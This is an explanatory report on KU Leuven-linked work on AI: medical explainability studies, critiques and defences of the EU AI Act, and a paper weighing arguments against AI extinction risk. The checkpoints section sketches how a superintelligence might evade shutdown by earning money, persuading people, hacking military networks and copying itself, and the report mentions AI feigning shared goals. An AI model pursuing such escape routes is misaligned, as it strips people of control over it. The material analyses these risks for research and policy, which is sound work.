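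Trusting an AI helps only when its advice is good. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, who have no connection with Leuven, tested the effect of explanations on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would improve accuracy on average whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time, but they would still make its mistakes more convincing. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a similar warning from a *Nature Medicine* study of family doctors and lay people.

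Verbert's group has better evidence for a slightly different approach, letting experts change the system. In a study with 74 healthcare experts, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared manual and automatic ways of improving a model's training data. Direct control over the data significantly improved the model's performance without reducing trust.

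A second study, *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025), looked at patients who are underrepresented in medical data. Algorithms can invent extra records for such groups, but the results may be absurd, such as a patient who is both obese and underweight. In the study, 35 healthcare experts guided the process and removed implausible records. This reduced the bias without making the model less accurate, and the experts' trust in the system rose.

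The group has also used a language model to explain the predictions of a separate model for heart disease risk. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. The chatbot gave counterfactual explanations, which told people what changes, such as a lower weight, would improve the prediction.

Of the study's 34 participants, 20 had used chatbots before and 14 had little or no experience of them. Using the system, 28 correctly identified the reasons for a prediction, 32 found ways to lower a sample patient's risk, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. Everyone received explanations, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

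Experienced users scored about 19% higher on the tasks than novices, and 65% of them used the charts to check the chatbot's advice, compared with 29% of novices. Yet both groups trusted it about equally. One novice trusted the application because nothing had given them a reason not to. The researchers saw no invented or harmful answers, so this trust did no damage in the study, but novices would be less likely to notice a bad answer because they checked less often.

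Their design guidelines include safeguards against this. The chatbot should suggest only changes that patients can make, and rules should filter out advice that makes no medical sense, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. A more basic safeguard is that anyone can enter a suggested change into the heart model and see whether the predicted risk falls. It is harder to check a language model's explanation of its own answer. A user can alter the question and see whether the answer changes, but there are endless alterations to try, and a wrong explanation may sound as convincing as a right one.

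## What do its philosophers, lawyers and social scientists say about AI's risks?

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar in PhELSI, argues that governments that automate the law can weaken the protection it gives, and that the EU's AI Act leaves too much of the checking to the companies it regulates. Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher of technology at KU Leuven, works with several colleagues on much larger risks, including human extinction. Valeria Pulignano, the sociologist in PhELSI, helped survey experts on what might reduce such large-scale risks.

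### Automated government

Public authorities use software to allocate benefits and assess asylum applications. This can make their decisions quicker and more consistent, but Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, warns that it can also replace the rule of law with "rule by law". Under the rule of law, the law limits those in power and applies to them as it does to everyone else. If rule by law replaces it, officials can still cite rules, but the rules no longer protect people.

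Much of the argument concerns programmers turning laws into code. Laws often contain open terms, such as "good reason", so that an official can take unusual circumstances into account, but a program needs a fixed test. For example, parents might lose a benefit if they report their income late without good reason. An official can excuse a parent who was in hospital, but a program that only compares two dates will withdraw the benefit and repeat the mistake in every similar case.

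Smuha sees five dangers in this. Governments may put efficiency ahead of rights, and programmers may gain influence over decisions that trained civil servants used to make. The law may become too rigid. Courts and parliaments may find it harder to see what the government is doing, and whoever controls the system can, with a few clicks, change how it treats everyone.

Smuha's main example of negligence is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud and often demanded large repayments over small errors. Smuha's examples of deliberate use include Hungary's plan to monitor Pride gatherings with facial recognition.

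The Dutch case supports only part of the argument. As Smuha acknowledges, the policy was already harsh, and the software applied it on a larger scale. Without the software, officials would still have enforced a bad rule, though probably against fewer families. Human officials can also be biased and inconsistent, so the fair comparison is with how an office actually worked before it automated.

Smuha's remedies include giving the public a say in what to automate and checking developers' choices as well as the decisions their systems produce. Smuha thinks existing EU law, including the AI Act, leaves serious gaps.

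### The dispute over the AI Act

Smuha and Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham set out the case against the Act in detail in their chapter *The European Union's AI Act* (2025). Both know the Act's origins well, as Yeung sat on the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI and Smuha coordinated the group until July 2019. The chapter is part of a handbook that opens with an introduction to AI by De Raedt, De Laet and Wannes Meert, so the handbook is also an example of Leuven's lawyers and computer scientists working together.

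The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts stricter requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. A company that sells hiring software would go through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether its product is on the Act's high-risk list. If it is, the company can still argue that the product poses no significant risk and so escape the requirements.
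2. Otherwise, it identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether what remains is "acceptable".
3. It declares that the product complies, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and appliances, and registers the product in an EU database.
4. A public authority can investigate later if it has reason to suspect a problem.

No one outside the company has to approve the product. Only certain biometric systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessment.

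Smuha and Yeung also object to the role of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so most companies will probably follow one. Private standards bodies write these standards, large companies have the most resources to take part, and the engineers involved rarely know much about human rights. Smuha and Yeung doubt that a standard can measure discrimination the way it can measure the strength of a cable.

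Their evidence comes from other products. In one comparison covering two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers can certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. This is suggestive, but stricter enforcement can also lead to more recalls.

The French PIP breast implant case shows that an independent check is not enough if the inspector looks only at paperwork. A German certifier approved the company's quality system without having to inspect the implants, which contained industrial silicone.

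Defenders of the Act can answer much of this. *Will the EU AI Act work?*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that more detailed rules would have quickly become outdated and left courts no room to interpret them. Guidelines can add detail later. The 2024 Act also contains safeguards beyond the four steps. A company that claims an exemption must justify it and register the system, and the Commission can overrule the claim. Authorities can demand documents, training data and, in exceptional cases, source code. People can complain, and those seriously affected by a high-risk system can often demand an explanation.

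Approval in advance would also need many expert inspectors, and EU countries were late in setting up even the lighter system. The defence is therefore fairly strong on practicality but weaker on protection. A rejected job applicant may never suspect that the software was at fault, and those who do complain can only do so after they have been harmed.

The dispute is still largely theoretical because most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for the rules.

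| Rules | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

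Stand-alone systems that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their makers substantially change them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes, but the kind of government software that worries Smuha most could remain exempt until then.

The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, more direct control over some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The office can inspect such companies, which partly answers the complaint that public authorities are too far removed from the actual checks. Smaller firms will still assess most of their hiring software themselves.

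### Three arguments against worrying about extinction

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and four colleagues collected arguments from interviews, blogs and opinion pieces and rewrote them as premises and conclusions. They take "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, although philosophers often include a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. The narrower meaning makes the arguments easier to test, but it leaves out a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, which would be closer to Smuha's concerns.

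They describe two main ways AI could lead to human extinction. People could use AI to make weapons such as new pathogens, or lose control of an AI whose goals conflict with human survival. The second usually involves superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

#### Distraction

The first premise of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today.

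Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Executives were powerful before anyone worried about superintelligence, and industries such as tobacco usually play down the dangers of their products. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

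They also reject the idea that concern about one risk must come at the expense of another, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. An analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while the risk of human extinction from AI was in the news.

A critic can reply that interest in present harms, though steady, might have grown faster without the distraction, but nobody can observe that alternative. The critic could test a narrower claim, such as that a particular research fund moved its money from discrimination to superintelligence, by checking the fund's accounts. But the distraction argument looks weak as a claim about politics in general. The EU's 2026 amendment banned tools for making fake intimate images, which already harm people, and its stated reasons for delaying the high-risk rules were practical.

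#### Human frailty

"Human frailty" here covers ignorance, carelessness, greed and similar failings, in organisations as well as individuals. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI can threaten human existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is true, reducing the relevant frailties will reduce the threat.
3. Reducing those frailties will therefore reduce the threat.
4. There are already other good reasons to reduce them.
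5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios such as an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that such scenarios deserve little extra money or attention.

Swoboda and colleagues mainly dispute the last premise. They argue that society can work on both problems, and that it may have to study a takeover to learn which human failings would matter most. They also question the first premise, because several research groups could each do something harmless that becomes dangerous in combination. A defender who counts the lack of coordination as a frailty makes the premise uninformative, since almost every technological accident then involves frailty by definition.

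Their last objection is that people may be unable to overcome these failings well enough, and superintelligence might allow only one attempt. This also weakens their own case, because if people are too frail to manage the danger, studying takeover scenarios may not save them either. The natural conclusion would be to avoid building such systems.

Better incident reporting and stronger safety departments would help against both ordinary and extreme accidents, so critics can still reasonably argue that the next million euros might be better spent on them than on research into AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a critic would have to show that society can't afford both. That is fair, but those asking for the extra money should also have to show what it would achieve.

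#### Checkpoints for intervention

The third argument is that humanity can prevent a dangerous superintelligence from taking over, because people would have several chances to stop it. They could refuse to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these opportunities come too late. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone tried to turn it off. The best opportunity is before anyone builds it, but developers would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. This is difficult because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and competition discourages caution. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for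 a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory took part in one.

A critic has two good answers. The first is that the failed pause shows that companies may be unwilling to stop, but the argument's conclusion is only that people are able to. This preserves the argument's logic, but an ability that nobody uses provides little reassurance.

The second answer is that the objections to the later checkpoints assume an AI that can already outwit everyone. If progress is gradual, there may be a long period in which AI systems are dangerous enough to cause alarm but still depend on people for repairs, power and chips. An AI that could hack a factory, for example, might not be able to run one for years. The disagreement is therefore largely about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, which the paper does not settle.

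### Systemic risks and ways to reduce them

The AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Smuha and Yeung call this threshold rather arbitrary, because smaller models can also be dangerous. The Commission can, however, classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

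Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who was also affiliated with KU Leuven, tried to make the idea more concrete in two studies he led, both from November 2024. Experts were preparing the EU's code of practice for these models at the time.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The researchers, who included Lauwaert, searched three databases and found 1,781 documents. They removed duplicates, screened the rest, and drew the categories from the 86 that remained.

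They also listed 50 sources of risk, such as races between developers and people's tendency to trust machines too much. The number depends on how finely they divided the subject. For example, "ability to persuade" and "widespread use of persuasion tools" are separate entries. The list was a first version based on a quick reading, and they did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. It is useful as a checklist, but a government can't use it to decide which risks to worry about most.

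The second study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 303 experts to rate 27 safety measures, and 76 completed the survey. Pulignano was a co-author. The experts rated each measure for each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and serious threats to public health, including weapons of mass destruction. The researchers prioritized eight measures. For each of these, the table shows the lowest and highest shares of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would work.

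| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Outside review of a company's testing methods | 63% | 83% |
| Independent audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Company structures for managing risk, such as board risk committees | 59% | 79% |
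| Limits set by a third party that would halt development or release | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

The results are opinions about ideal conditions, because the researchers told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. Only six participants (7.9%) came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. The survey did not weigh the costs, so participants who agreed that a measure would work did not necessarily support adopting it.

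The feasibility figures should also be read with caution. At least 91% of the experts were counted as considering every measure feasible, but this includes everyone who did not tick "not feasible".

The final code of practice appeared in July 2025, and much of its safety chapter resembles the list. Companies that sign the code agree to assess large-scale risks before releasing a model, report serious incidents and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. They also agree to outside evaluations, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is weaker on risk limits than the measure in the survey, because companies set their own.

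The code requires companies to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, although the survey had a separate set of questions about it. But companies must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Many of the measures were already in companies' voluntary promises, and the Act itself requires incident reporting for these models, so the survey should not get credit for all this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must comply with the Act in some other way.

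### The chair, the conferences and their backers

Lauwaert holds KU Leuven's Chair of Ethics and AI, which has helped organise two conferences on large-scale risks. The first took place at the Institute of Philosophy from 26 to 28 May 2025. The chair organised it with the Ramsey Lab, a philosophy of science group in Leuven, according to *International Conference on Large-Scale AI Risks*, a notice from the Dutch academic network 4TU.Ethics and Technology.

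PhilEvents' *Large-Scale Risks of AI* lists the announced speakers as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer security specialist Dawn Song and the Google DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel. *Thoughts from the International Conference on Large Scale AI Risk in Leuven* (Kempermann, 2025) describes a broadly interdisciplinary audience, although most presenters had some background in philosophy.

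The Future of Life Institute joined the chair in organising the second conference, planned for 23 and 24 June 2026. Rebera (2025), in *The Large-Scale Risks of AI*, announced two main speakers: Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control superintelligence, and Werner Stengg, a European Commission official. The call for papers covered bioterrorism, misinformation, AI systems that only pretend to share human goals, and whether AI could have moral rights.

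The chair's funder is unclear, because Rebera's announcement does not name one. KU Leuven describes its endowed chairs as projects that private partners support for at least three years, so a company or foundation may pay for this one. The Future of Life Institute's role in the conference is not evidence that it funds Lauwaert's post.

Uuk worked at the institute while co-writing the extinction paper, the taxonomy and the survey, and two of the survey's five other authors also worked there. All three papers disclose these affiliations. The institute campaigns for limits on powerful AI, so it has an interest in showing that extinction is a serious concern and that strict safety measures would work, though this doesn't make the papers' arguments wrong.

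None of the three papers lists Leuven.AI as an affiliation. Pulignano and Smuha are on the institute's membership list through PhELSI, although Smuha listed the University of Toronto on the 2026 article about automated government. Lauwaert, Swoboda, Andrew Rebera and Ann-Katrien Oimann all listed KU Leuven's Institute of Philosophy on the extinction paper.
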